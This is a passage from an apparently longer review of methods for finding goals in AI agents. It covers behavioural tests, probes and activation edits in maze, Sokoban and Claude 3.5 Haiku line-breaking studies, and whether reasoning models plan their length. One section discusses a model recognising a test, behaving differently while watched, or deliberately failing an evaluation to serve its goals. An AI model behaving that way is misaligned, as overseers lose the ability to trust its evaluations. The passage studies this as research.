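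Vending-Bench, a benchmark that Pihlakas and colleagues discuss, is closer to the warehouse example. Language models run a simulated vending machine, managing its stock, orders, prices and daily fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. An agent that forgets what it has ordered may overstock the warehouse even if it has a target of 100.

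### Skills, beliefs and hidden preferences

Everitt and colleagues (2025) try to separate an agent's goals from its skills. Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method as measuring what the agent can do in controlled settings, calculating the best performance those abilities allow, and then comparing that with the agent's actual behaviour. If a warehouse agent's counts are off by up to 10 units, it can't be expected to keep the stock within a narrower range than 90 to 110. If the stock varies between 85 and 115, the agent is doing only slightly worse than the best it could do.

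It is hard to decide which skills to measure. In BioBlue's single-level task, both models showed that they could correct a shortage and wait out a surplus. They may still have failed with two levels because they couldn't keep track of both over a long history. A developer who tested only the single-level skills could mistake those failures for evidence about the models' goals.

Developers can also make changes that shouldn't matter. Arghal and colleagues mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids in their navigation task and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the language model's performance, which suggests that it wasn't relying on incidental features of the layout. In the warehouse, developers could renumber the bays or list the products in a different order. If this changed the stock level, the agent would be responding to something other than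 stock and costs.

Irrelevant objects can still attract a model that passes such checks. In another of Arghal and colleagues' grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It may have preferred that side anyway, but it also reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in matching grids without a key.

Even when an agent has all the skills it needs, different goals can produce the same behaviour. This is a severe problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour, because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. More realistic rewards can also be hard to distinguish. One agent might lose a point for each unit above or below 100, while another loses points equal to the square of the difference. Both will keep exactly 100 units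 whenever they can.

To tell these two agents apart, the developers could offer each a choice between two suppliers. One always leaves the warehouse 10 units short, while the other leaves it 20 units short half the time and fully stocked otherwise. The first agent expects to lose 10 points with either supplier, so it has no preference. The second expects to lose 100 points with the steady supplier and 200 with the erratic one, so it chooses the steady one. Without such a test, the developers couldn't predict what either agent would do if its supplies became unreliable.

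Standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning also assume that the agent behaves optimally. Later methods allow for mistakes, but they need a model of how the agent makes them. If that model is wrong, the inferred reward may be wrong too.

Goals are also hard to separate from beliefs. An agent that wants 90 sellable units and believes that a tenth of its stock is damaged will keep 100 units, just like an agent that wants 100. If both learn that all their goods are undamaged, the first should let its stock fall to 90. Bellot and colleagues (2025) proved limits on inferring goals that arise partly from such mistaken beliefs and partly from changed conditions, so successful tests in one warehouse don't guarantee the same behaviour in another.

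### Disturbances a model doesn't notice

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Arghal and colleagues note that it could even fail an evaluation on purpose if that served its goals. An agent that wanted to fill the warehouse might keep the stock at 100 while it thought the developers were testing it. Free goods from an unknown sender and a holding cost that halves overnight could both reveal the test.

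Developers can reduce this risk by hiding the cause of a disturbance while leaving its effect visible, as in the canagliflozin trial, where patients lost sugar without noticing. The agent still needs to see its stock to correct it, but the extra units could arrive as a slight increase in customer returns, and the holding cost could change by no more than it normally does.

Small disturbances take longer to detect. Suppose customers return one extra unit a day, which would raise the stock by 10 if the agent didn't respond. Suppose also that the stock normally varies with a standard deviation of 8 units and that each departure from the average fades by a tenth a day. Because the stock on one day is similar to the stock on the next, 190 daily readings give only about as much information about the average as 10 independent ones. The standard error of the average is then about 2.5 units, small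 enough to distinguish a rise of 10 from no rise. In a simulation, developers can collect those readings quickly by running many copies of the agent at once.

Some tests are hard to hide from the agent, such as a surplus of 60 units or a warehouse without bays. The developers could look through ordinary records for similar events, such as a supplier's mistake that left the warehouse overstocked, but other things may have changed at the same time. They could also apply disturbances of the same size in both an obvious and an inconspicuous form. If the agent keeps the stock at 100 only when the disturbance is obvious, it may be reacting to the test itself.

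## Finding a target inside a network

Behavioural tests pick out an agent with a stored target mainly by ruling out the alternatives. Researchers who can read and rewrite an agent's activations can look for the target itself. For the warehouse agent, the search would have five steps:

1. Find the current value, a pattern of activations that rises and falls with the stock.
2. Find the reference value, a pattern that encodes 100 and stays the same when the stock changes.
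3. Find the comparator, where the network combines the two into a shortfall or surplus.
4. Trace the shortfall to the output, which is the size of the order.
5. Change the reference value alone and check whether the stock settles at the new level.

Researchers look for the current stock first because it is the easiest value to find. It changes every day, so they can look for activations that change with it. A target that is always 100 can't be found this way, but they can follow the stock signal through the network and see what it is combined with.

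In the last step it is easy to edit the wrong variable. The proportional controller from the earlier example orders 0.8 units for each unit of shortfall, while a supplier delivers 20 units and a fifth of the stock leaves each day. Raising its target from 100 to 130 moves the stock to 124. Lowering its internal stock reading by 30 units, so that a stock of 100 registers as 70, also moves the stock to 124. Because orders depend only on the difference between target and reading, the two edits produce the same stock under any disturbance.

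Researchers can tell the target from the reading by holding each one at a fixed value. With the target fixed at 130, the agent still regulates the stock, and 10 extra deliveries a day raise it by only 10 units. With the reading fixed at 70, the agent orders 24 units every day whatever happens. The stock climbs to 220, and 10 extra deliveries a day raise it by another 50 units.

### What a probe shows

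The usual tool for finding the current value and the reference value is a probe. To build the simplest kind, a linear probe, researchers record the activations h while the agent works, note the true stock v at each moment, and choose weights w and a constant b so that the estimate

v̂ = w·h + b

comes as close to v as possible. They then try the probe on new data and often report R², the share of the variation in v that its estimates account for.

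A high R² means that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the agent receives the number of bays as an input, but its later layers ignore it. A probe trained on warehouses of different sizes could still recover the number perfectly from the early activations, even though the number has no effect on the agent's orders.

A powerful probe can also compute a quantity itself instead of reading it from the network. If the agent receives camera images of the shelves, a large enough probe could learn to count the goods in them, so its success would not show whether the agent counts.

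*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a quantity that researchers could read but not reliably control. A nonlinear probe on the last few tokens of a model's reasoning predicted how firmly the model had settled on its next action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. A baseline based on length alone reached 0.64, so much of the probe's success may have come from length. When the researchers changed the activations at the same place, they couldn't reliably make the model choose the action they intended. They note that without an edit already known to steer this model, they couldn't check whether their methods were capable of working.

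### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

Predicting line breaks provides a clear example of a comparator. Emails, source code and scanned articles often wrap their text at a fixed width, so a language model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model receives text as tokens, which are numbered chunks of a few letters each, with no picture of the page and no character counts. Even so, when the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model was predicting the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

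In the main example, the text wraps at 50 characters and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", takes up 9 with the space before it, and the model correctly predicts a line break. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits, and the model continues the line.

**The current value** is the number of characters in the line so far. A linear probe on the activations after an early layer predicts it with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a twisting curve rather than a straight line, despite the linear probe's accuracy. Six dimensions account for 95% of the variance in these averages.

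The model builds this count from rough estimates. Attention heads let one token draw information from earlier ones. Several of these heads in effect multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by the average token length, about four characters, and then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and adding heads from the second layer raises it to 0.97.

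The reference value is the line width, which the model has to infer from earlier lines. On each newline token, the model represents this width as the number of characters since the previous newline. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how the model combines lines of slightly different lengths. It might use the longest line or give more weight to recent ones.

**The comparator** is another set of attention heads. A head computes a *query* from the current token and a *key* from each earlier token, and draws most on the tokens whose keys best match the query. In these heads, the query carries the character count and the keys on newline tokens carry the line width. Cosine similarity is 1 for patterns that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Before the patterns for count and width enter the head, their similarity peaks at about 0.25. After the head's weights transform them, it reaches about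 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore draws strongly on the newline when the line is almost full.

A simplified version in two dimensions shows how this works. Put each count i on a circle at an angle of 2i degrees and each width k at 2k degrees. If the head rotates the count by 16 degrees, the equivalent of eight characters, the match between the two is

cos(2(i + 8 − k)°)

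The head's match score is largest when eight characters remain, so a count of 42 matches a width of 50 perfectly and a width of 80 only half as well. If the model stored both quantities as plain numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with the width instead of peaking near the limit. Two dimensions still give an imprecise comparison, since a width of 55 scores 0.98 for the same count. The extra twists in the model's curve make neighbouring values easier to tell apart.

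One head isn't enough to estimate how many characters remain. For example, one that Gurnee and colleagues studied produces similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17. Other heads use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs gives a good estimate.

**The output** depends on that estimate and on the length of the word the model is about to predict. Late in the network, the two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary achieved an AUC of 0.91, which means it would rank a place where the line should break above one where it shouldn't 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

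### Which quantities the researchers edited

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the character count at the end of the aluminum prompt. They subtracted the average activation for the true count of 42 and added the average for some other count c:

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The researchers did this in three early layers, at the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions that carry the count changed whether the model broke the line. A similar edit to the dimensions that carry the number of characters remaining also worked. Erasing either set of dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where a newline came next, so these dimensions seem fairly specific to this task.

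These edits changed the current value and the comparator's result. The study reports no edit of the line width alone, which would be the most direct test of whether the width acts as a reference value. The experiment would replace the pattern for a width of 50 on the earlier newlines with the pattern for 60, and check whether the model now writes "aluminum" on the same line.

The researchers disrupted the model's line-break prediction with what they call a visual illusion. They inserted the string @@ into the aluminum prompt without changing the line lengths. In files that record changes to code, @@ often appears where it makes sense to restart the character count, and some attention heads that normally link each newline to the previous one also respond to it. The insertion may have corrupted the model's measure of the line width, but it could have affected other quantities too. Most of the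 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and those with a large effect were mostly code symbols or separators.

The evidence for a comparator is good even without an experiment that edits the width. Researchers can identify the count and the width separately and can read from the weights how the heads align the two. The same heads also work for many widths, whereas a fixed rule of stopping at 50 characters would fail on a page wrapped at 60.

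The line width is still not a lasting goal, because the model takes it from the page. In a document wrapped at 80 characters, the limit is 80. The weights contain the comparator, but each document supplies the reference value. Similarly, a target stated in a prompt may last only as long as the prompt. An agent that kept 100 units in every warehouse without being told to would need to have the reference value in its weights as well.

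### Editing goals in mazes

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to redirect an agent from inside its network. The agent had learned to head for the top-right corner of a maze because the cheese was always near there in training. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers found that eleven of these channels tracked the cheese.

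Raising one of the 32,768 activations at that stage often made the network go to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. The researchers also copied the eleven channels from one maze into another. This changed the most likely move at a key junction in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% is a control for how often copying changes behaviour for reasons unrelated to the cheese.

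Editing the channels gave only partial control over where the network went. It was harder to steer the network to places far from the route to the top-right corner, and it sometimes failed to go to the edited location, just as it sometimes failed to go to real cheese. Moving the real cheese redirected the network more reliably than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network must have tracked the cheese's location too.

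In navigation, the goal's position is the reference value, so this experiment comes close to changing the reference alone. But the network gets that position from the image of the maze, as Haiku gets the line width from the text. The edit changes the cheese's apparent position but does not change whatever makes the network go towards cheese.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) examines an agent in which the comparison is easier to see. The agent heads for the nearest region whose internal representation resembles the goal's, even when a shorter path leads straight to the goal. When the researchers gave a patch of one room the goal's representation, the agent often detoured through that patch on its way to the real goal.

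### Editing plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes to read a Sokoban network's plans. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Similar probes given only the board did much worse, so the original probes probably weren't working out the plans themselves. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the plans they decoded got better.

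They then edited the agent's plans in 200 levels that had a short and a long route. They added the probe's pattern for "never steps here" along the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. In another 200 levels, the same method made the agent push a box the long way round in 56% to 81% of cases. Random patterns of similar size had average success rates of 4% to 34%. A meaningless edit can therefore produce the intended behaviour about a third of the time, so a success rate means little without this comparison.

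*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that individual channels in a network of the same design hold the plan, so researchers can read it without a probe. Erasing what 59 of these channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the network's solve rate by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 channels.

The channels were also better than probes for changing the agent's actions. Editing the channels for box movements produced the chosen action in 86% of cases, compared with 83% for earlier probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53% and 21%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Such channels help a probe predict the plan, but editing them has little effect on the agent's actions.

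Both studies edited the plans the network makes to reach its targets. This shows that the agent follows its plans, but not that it would pursue a different target. The network has channels that mark the target squares and help stop planned paths from continuing past them. Changing one of those marks without changing the board would be closer to the last step of the search.

### Goals in a language model agent

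Arghal and colleagues gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B each grid as text and instructed it to reach the goal square. A probe with one hidden layer identified what was on each square with roughly 70% to 75% accuracy, compared with about 39% for a linear probe. On the largest grids, 15 squares on a side, the decoded positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares from the true ones.

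A second decoder was meant to read the model's planned moves. After the model had reasoned, this decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy was much lower on longer plans, reaching about 7% at best for five moves in a row, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

The decoded maps may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. Some of these would be right by chance, since there are only four possible moves. The decoded maps also left out information that the model was using. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87%, depending on grid size, were right on the true grid.

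The probes had no category for keys, so they can't show how the model represented the useless key it picked up in 17% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. Researchers who look only for the goal an agent was given could easily miss such an influence.

Editing the model's activations proved much harder than reading them. The researchers prepared pairs of grids in which either the agent or the goal was in a different place, copied activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the model's move changed. Copying a single layer did not change the move in any of 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once changed it, whether they were copied at the tokens that described the grid or just before the answer. But the first is almost the same as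 showing the model the other grid, and the second is almost the same as copying the answer, so neither result shows where a goal is stored.

An edit may also change what an agent does without moving it towards the new goal. In *ManipScope* (2026), researchers replaced some of a robot controller's internal representations with those from a run under a different instruction. The robot's planned movements changed, but the researchers couldn't establish that they went usefully towards the other instruction's target. In the warehouse example, if the edited value is the agent's target, changing it from 100 to 130 should raise the stock, and changing it to 70 should lower it. If both edits made the stock erratic, the value would be something the agent depends on, but probably not its target.

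*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two more selective edits to an attention head. Replacing the query changes what the head searches for, while replacing the keys and values changes the information it searches and retrieves. The researchers used such replacements to steer a model towards an intended sub-goal in a new context. In Haiku's line-breaking heads, the count is in the query and the width is in the keys, so replacing only the keys on earlier newlines could provide the missing test of the line width.

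### A thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can read a network's goals from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained other classifiers to tell, from a network's weights alone, which task it had learned. Neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers did better than chance. They conclude that a goal has no unique signature in a network, because many different sets of weights can implement the same goal.

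Yet the weights determine everything these networks do. Running each network on a few well-chosen examples would probably have revealed its task, so the weights contained the information in a form the classifiers couldn't use. A common reason is that a network's hidden units have no fixed order. Swapping two of them, along with their connections, rearranges the list of weights but leaves every output the same. Ten hidden units can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so very few networks in a training set of 1,000 would be arranged alike.

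Activation interventions avoid this problem because they take place inside one network. Researchers can vary the stock, or the position of the cheese, and see which activations in that network respond. The objection does imply that a target found in one warehouse agent might look different in another with the same training, though how different is an empirical question. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and connections in four more Sokoban networks trained from different random initial weights.

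Two other arguments by Rajcic and Søgaard also apply to interventions. A single system may pursue one goal through several mechanisms, as the maze network seems to, so changing one of them may have little effect. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the system. They imagine a mouse that finds cheese by searching for something yellow. Researchers could locate and edit its representation of yellow without being able to tell, from the brain alone, that the search leads to cheese. Similarly, researchers who found a pattern that encodes 100 couldn't tell from the pattern alone whether it refers to the actual stock or the recorded stock.

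### When a search finds nothing

A failed search is only weak evidence that a network has no target, because a search can fail in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues at first made little progress in understanding line breaking because they used only probes and copied activations. They trained probes for the wrong quantities, including a mixture of position and line width, didn't expect the width to appear only on newline tokens, and looked for a straight line instead of a curve. They got further with a method that splits activations into many simpler features without being told what to look for, but they couldn't tell what the features represented until they tested them on specially wrapped text. The search was this difficult even though the quantities are easy to calculate from the text, and researchers who study an agent may not know which quantity its target concerns.

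A search of the warehouse agent could go wrong just as easily. Researchers may look for the wrong number, as with the agent that aims for 120 but settles at 100. If the network holds several copies of the target, changing one may have no effect. The agent might also represent only how much is still missing. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice in which brain cells tracked the animals' progress through a task, and argue that an animal needn't represent a goal explicitly to reach it.

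Failing to find a target may be only weak evidence that an agent doesn't have one, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose researchers think it equally likely that an agent does or doesn't have a target. Their method detects 40% of real targets and falsely reports one in 5% of agents without a target. If they find nothing, the probability that the agent has a target falls only from 50% to 39%. If they find one, it rises to 89%. If the method instead detected 95% of real targets, finding nothing would lower the probability to 5%.

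Researchers can test their search method on agents with known targets. They could train agents to follow a desired level that varies between episodes, check that each one does so, and then run the same search. If the method misses these targets, failing to find one in another agent is almost no evidence that the agent lacks one. Such a failure is stronger evidence if the method finds the known targets, although an agent that formed its own target might store it in another way.

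Finding what produces the behaviour is more convincing. In Sokoban, the network loses 0.1 points for each move, and after training it usually takes short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations in its path channels don't reflect route length, so it doesn't seem to store the length of each route and choose the smallest. Planned routes grow outwards from the boxes and the targets, a few squares at a time. Once a route connects a box to a target, it suppresses the other routes, and short routes usually connect first.

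Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by starting the network with two partly planned routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. The network took the longer route when both had two squares left to plan, but took the shorter one when the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two.

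## Reasoning length: a planned amount or a pressure to stop?

The Sokoban network usually takes short routes without storing their lengths. A similar question arises for reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their thinking before they answer. They write more before answering hard questions than easy ones. They may be aiming for a length that suits the question, or they may keep writing until a growing tendency to finish becomes strong enough to stop them.

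Many open models enclose their reasoning between two special tokens, and the reasoning ends when the model produces the second, the end-of-reasoning marker. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

In the simplest plan, the model sets a total of N tokens, keeps count, and stops at N. The simplest pressure is a constant probability p of stopping after each token, which produces an average length of 1/p tokens. If p is 1/1,000 for easy questions and 1/4,000 for hard ones, the model will average 1,000 tokens on the easy questions and 4,000 on the hard ones without storing either number.

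### Predicting length before reasoning begins

In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that models plan how long their reasoning will be. They studied models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly versions of Qwen, on maths problems with five levels of difficulty. They recorded each model's activations after it read the question but before it wrote any reasoning, and trained linear probes to predict the number of reasoning tokens that would follow. On held-out problems, the correlation between predicted and actual lengths was above 0.8, and later layers gave better predictions.

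The researchers then looked for what differs between hard and easy questions. For each level i from 2 to 5, they subtracted the average activation for level 1:

r_i = mean(h at level i) − mean(h at level 1)

The four resulting vectors were almost parallel, with cosine similarities of about 0.99. Their lengths increased with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the number of extra tokens the models wrote.

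To test whether this direction affects reasoning, Sheng and colleagues averaged the four vectors into one, r, and added a multiple of it to the activations:

h′ = h + λr

Negative values of λ generally shortened the reasoning and positive values lengthened it, while the final answer stayed about the same length. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

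| Model | λ = −0.2 | No edit | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 959 | 7,428 | 7,785 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 | 6,998 | 8,380 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 | 6,366 | 5,137 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 | 5,881 | 7,274 |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 | 8,088 | 9,863 |

The 14-billion-parameter model is an exception, because adding the vector shortened its reasoning too. In the 32-billion-parameter R1 model, subtracting the vector cut accuracy from 56% to 17%, which is worse than guessing among four choices, so an edit this strong probably disrupts more than length. Adding a moderate amount of the vector raised the same model's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 64% to 67.5%.

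The vector works at least partly through the end-of-reasoning marker. Subtracting the vector raised the marker's score and adding it lowered the score, with much smaller effects on randomly chosen tokens.

### Difficulty can look like a plan

Models reason longer on hard problems, so a probe that detects only difficulty will also predict length. A stricter test would check whether the probe still predicts length among problems that are equally hard for the model. Sheng and colleagues show that their probe predicts longer reasoning for questions altered by an attack that makes models overthink, but the model may also represent the altered questions as harder.

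A plan made before the first token can't account for all the variation in length. The researchers had each model answer every question eight times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. The activations before the first token are the same in all eight runs, so the differences in length between those runs must arise during the reasoning.

The vector has the same ambiguity as the probe. It is computed as the difference between hard and easy questions, and a model that represents a question as harder may become less likely to stop without planning an amount of reasoning. The match between the vectors' lengths and the extra tokens is suggestive, but it rests on four averages that all rise with difficulty.

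The researchers added the vector at every layer and every position, so it kept acting throughout the reasoning. This is like a supplier delivering extra goods to the warehouse every day, which raises the stock without changing the agent's target. Adding the vector only before the reasoning starts would better test whether the model plans its reasoning length, because the model would have to carry the changed amount forward itself.

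Sheng and colleagues multiplied the marker's score by a constant to try to rule out a simple change in the pressure to stop. Doubling the score changed the reasoning length by less than 4% in four of five models. In the fifth, reasoning fell from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but the final answer grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and accuracy dropped from 92% to 56%. Multiplying the score by 0.8 reduced accuracy to almost zero in every model. They conclude that planning causes the changes in the marker's score rather than resulting from them.

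These results show that crude changes to the marker's score don't reproduce the vector's effect, but they can be explained without a planned amount of reasoning. If the score stayed negative or far too low for the marker to be chosen, then jumped when the model finished the problem, doubling it would do little until just before the end.

The researchers also report that the vector changes the scores of words such as "Wait", which often introduce further checking. This only weakly supports their view, because the largest change they list for "Wait" is less than one ten-millionth.

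### Signals of progress

A model that followed a plan would also need to track how much it had written. In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) trained a linear probe on the last layer's activations to predict a related quantity, the fraction of the reasoning completed so far. They labelled the jth token of an N-token trace j/N. The probe was accurate enough to run a progress bar.

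The probe's estimate sometimes fell, often when the model began checking its work by solving the problem again in another way. A count of tokens never goes down, so the probe must be detecting something else, perhaps how close the model seems to an answer. The estimate could also fall if the model revised a planned total upwards, but then the plan would depend on how the reasoning was going.

Pushing the activations along the probe's direction shortened the reasoning. With a limit of 512 tokens, one model solved 100 problems from a maths test, up from 36. On another problem, about seating eight people at a round table, the edited model finished its reasoning in 806 tokens, while the original was still rechecking its work after 2,048.

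Eisenstadt and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model uses the signal to control its reasoning. However, they made the edit after all the attention layers, close to where the network computes its token scores. Adding a fixed vector there roughly amounts to giving some tokens a constant bonus and others a constant penalty. This could shorten the reasoning by favouring decisive words over hesitant ones, even if the model does not normally use an estimate of its progress.

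*Fuel Gauge* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead reads the fraction of reasoning remaining from a layer halfway through the network. This "fuel level" starts at 1 and falls to 0. A small predictor fits a straight line to the readings and extends it to zero to estimate the total length. If the level is 0.75 after 1,000 tokens, for example, the predicted total is 4,000.

On GPQA Diamond, this method's error for Qwen3-8B was 27% of the average length, compared with 58% for a similar predictor trained to give the total directly. This could mean that the activations encode relative progress more clearly than an absolute amount. But the comparison is not entirely even, because the direct predictor learned from questions with different typical lengths.

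Yang and colleagues could also lengthen or shorten the reasoning by editing the activations to raise or lower the fuel reading. They argue that this would not work if the signal were an accidental correlate of length. This is good evidence that the edited activations affect length, but editing activations that carried a pressure to stop would have the same effect. They attribute the variation in length with difficulty to a balance in training between reward for longer reasoning and a penalty for departing from a more concise starting model, an explanation that does not mention a stored amount.

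*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also finds that a linear probe can estimate progress, though less well in long traces, and warns that the signal may partly reflect token position and expected length. *ROM* (2026) controls for position in testing a probe trained to distinguish useful reasoning from the redundant reasoning that follows a correct solution. The probe was right 86% of the time, while a classifier given only the token's position did no better than chance.

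Models carry information about difficulty, progress and whether they have already solved the problem. No study appears to have found a mechanism that compares the tokens a model has used with a total it planned. The line-breaking study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model compares the number of characters in a line with a limit, so a language model can learn this kind of comparison, but in that case the limit came from the text rather than from the model's own plan.

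### The moment of stopping

If a pressure to stop builds up during reasoning, it might be visible in the marker's score. *SyncThink* (2026) ranks the marker among the tokens the model could write next. Its rank falls below 10,000th as the model restates the problem, then rises to about 1,000th as it finds an approach. This looks like a tendency to finish that grows in stages.

Yet the final step seems to be abrupt, whatever builds up earlier. A token in 1,000th place still has almost no chance of appearing, and Yang and colleagues found that the end marker's probability stays near zero until the model stops. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that reasons in vectors instead of words. The similarity between its current vector and the end marker typically stays below 0.2, then rises sharply near the answer.

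*The termination circuit: how reasoning models stop thinking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, investigates what makes Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, stop reasoning on school maths problems. The author cut the reasoning off at various points and forced the model to answer. It could often answer correctly well before it would have stopped. The post gives two figures for how far through its reasoning the model typically was when it could first do this, about 30% in one place and about half in another.

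The author then took the sentence in which the model states its final answer and inserted it earlier, at a point where the model could already answer correctly. The end-of-reasoning marker became the most likely next token in 94% of traces, but in only 8% when the same sentence contained a different number. This happened in 16% when the correct sentence was inserted before the model could reliably answer, and never when the inserted sentence wasn't an answer.

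A model committed to a planned number of tokens should have kept writing after the early answer. This one was ready to stop, apparently because the stated answer matched one it had already worked out. It seems to have compared two answers rather than two lengths. This resembles a stopping habit with a check, since the sentence stating the answer makes the model ready to stop only when the number is right.

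Disabling four components near the end of the network left the model unable to stop, although its text remained coherent. Copying the internal state from the real stopping point to an earlier sentence made the model stop there in about 99% of cases. The best single direction recovered only about 20% of this effect. Sheng and colleagues' vector may therefore influence how soon a model reaches its stopping condition without being that condition.

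The post reports the same mechanism in two larger models, of 8 and 24 billion parameters. All the tests used maths problems, which have short answers that a model can state and check. An essay or a long piece of research has no such answer, so something else may end the reasoning in those tasks.

### Asking for a length and training for one

If a model had an adjustable length target, an instruction might change it, but ordinary reasoning models respond only weakly to requests for a given length. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 8,000 tokens on competition problems whatever budget the prompt stated. Raising the budget from 2,000 tokens to 32,000 lengthened its responses by only 5%. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024.

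This means developers who need a firm limit have to impose it from outside, though the model might still have an internal plan for length based on the question rather than the instruction. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) imposed a limit by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker once the budget ran out, which controlled length better than prompting. Stopping a model this way doesn't give it a length target, just as a supplier running out of goods doesn't give a warehouse agent a stock target.

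Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters to follow the request. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each maths problem, with the number drawn at random from 100 to 4,000. The reward was

reward = C − α|n* − n|

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, n* is the requested length, n is the actual length and α is 0.0003. Missing the request by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3 points, so a correct answer that far off still scores higher than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. A correct answer earns the most at exactly n*, even if the problem needs fewer tokens.

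On maths problems, the average length was within about 3% of the requested length, but answers that were too long and too short cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, which counts both, was 18%, and further training reduced it to 10%. On general reasoning tasks, which weren't part of this training, the average length was off by about 20% to 40%.

A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a ceiling:

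reward = C × clip(α(n* − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. A correct answer at the limit earns 0.5, and a shorter correct answer earns more. This model adapts its output length to the problem while staying under the limit, so n* is an upper limit rather than the length the model settles at.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used a plain length penalty with no requested number:

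reward = C × [1 − α σ((n − m)/s)]

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same problem, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. With α at 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.90. A correct answer one standard deviation shorter than average earns about 0.95, and one that is one standard deviation longer earns about 0.85. A shorter correct answer always earns more, so only the risk of getting the problem wrong keeps the model from shortening its reasoning further.

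Arora and Zanette say that α does not target a precise length, and the resulting lengths depend on the problem. With α at 0.2, a 7-billion-parameter model used 83% fewer tokens on school maths but only 27% fewer on competition problems. On a third set of problems, the model backtracked about 6 times per problem instead of 19, so it saved tokens partly by reconsidering less.

Length also fell on two of the test sets when α was zero. Arora and Zanette traced this to a quirk of common training software that does not appear in the reward formula. The software divided each response's contribution to training by its length. When they removed this division, the lengths no longer changed.

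Even when the reward specifies a number of tokens, the model may settle at a different one. *PixelThink* (2025) trained an image-reasoning model with a penalty for each token over a budget, and the model often finished far below that budget. *E1* avoids absolute numbers by training models to follow a requested level of effort, so a hard problem can still get more tokens than an easy one.

L1 is the best candidate here for a model with a length target, since its output length follows the requested length over a wide range. But it could do this without counting tokens, if a request for 500 tokens selects a terse style and a request for 4,000 selects a style with more checking. Aggarwal and Welleck found that words associated with self-correction were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token outputs as in 512-token ones, which fits this explanation. L1's larger errors on unfamiliar tasks also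 fit it, because a simple token counter should work equally well on any subject.

### Lengthening and shortening the reasoning midway

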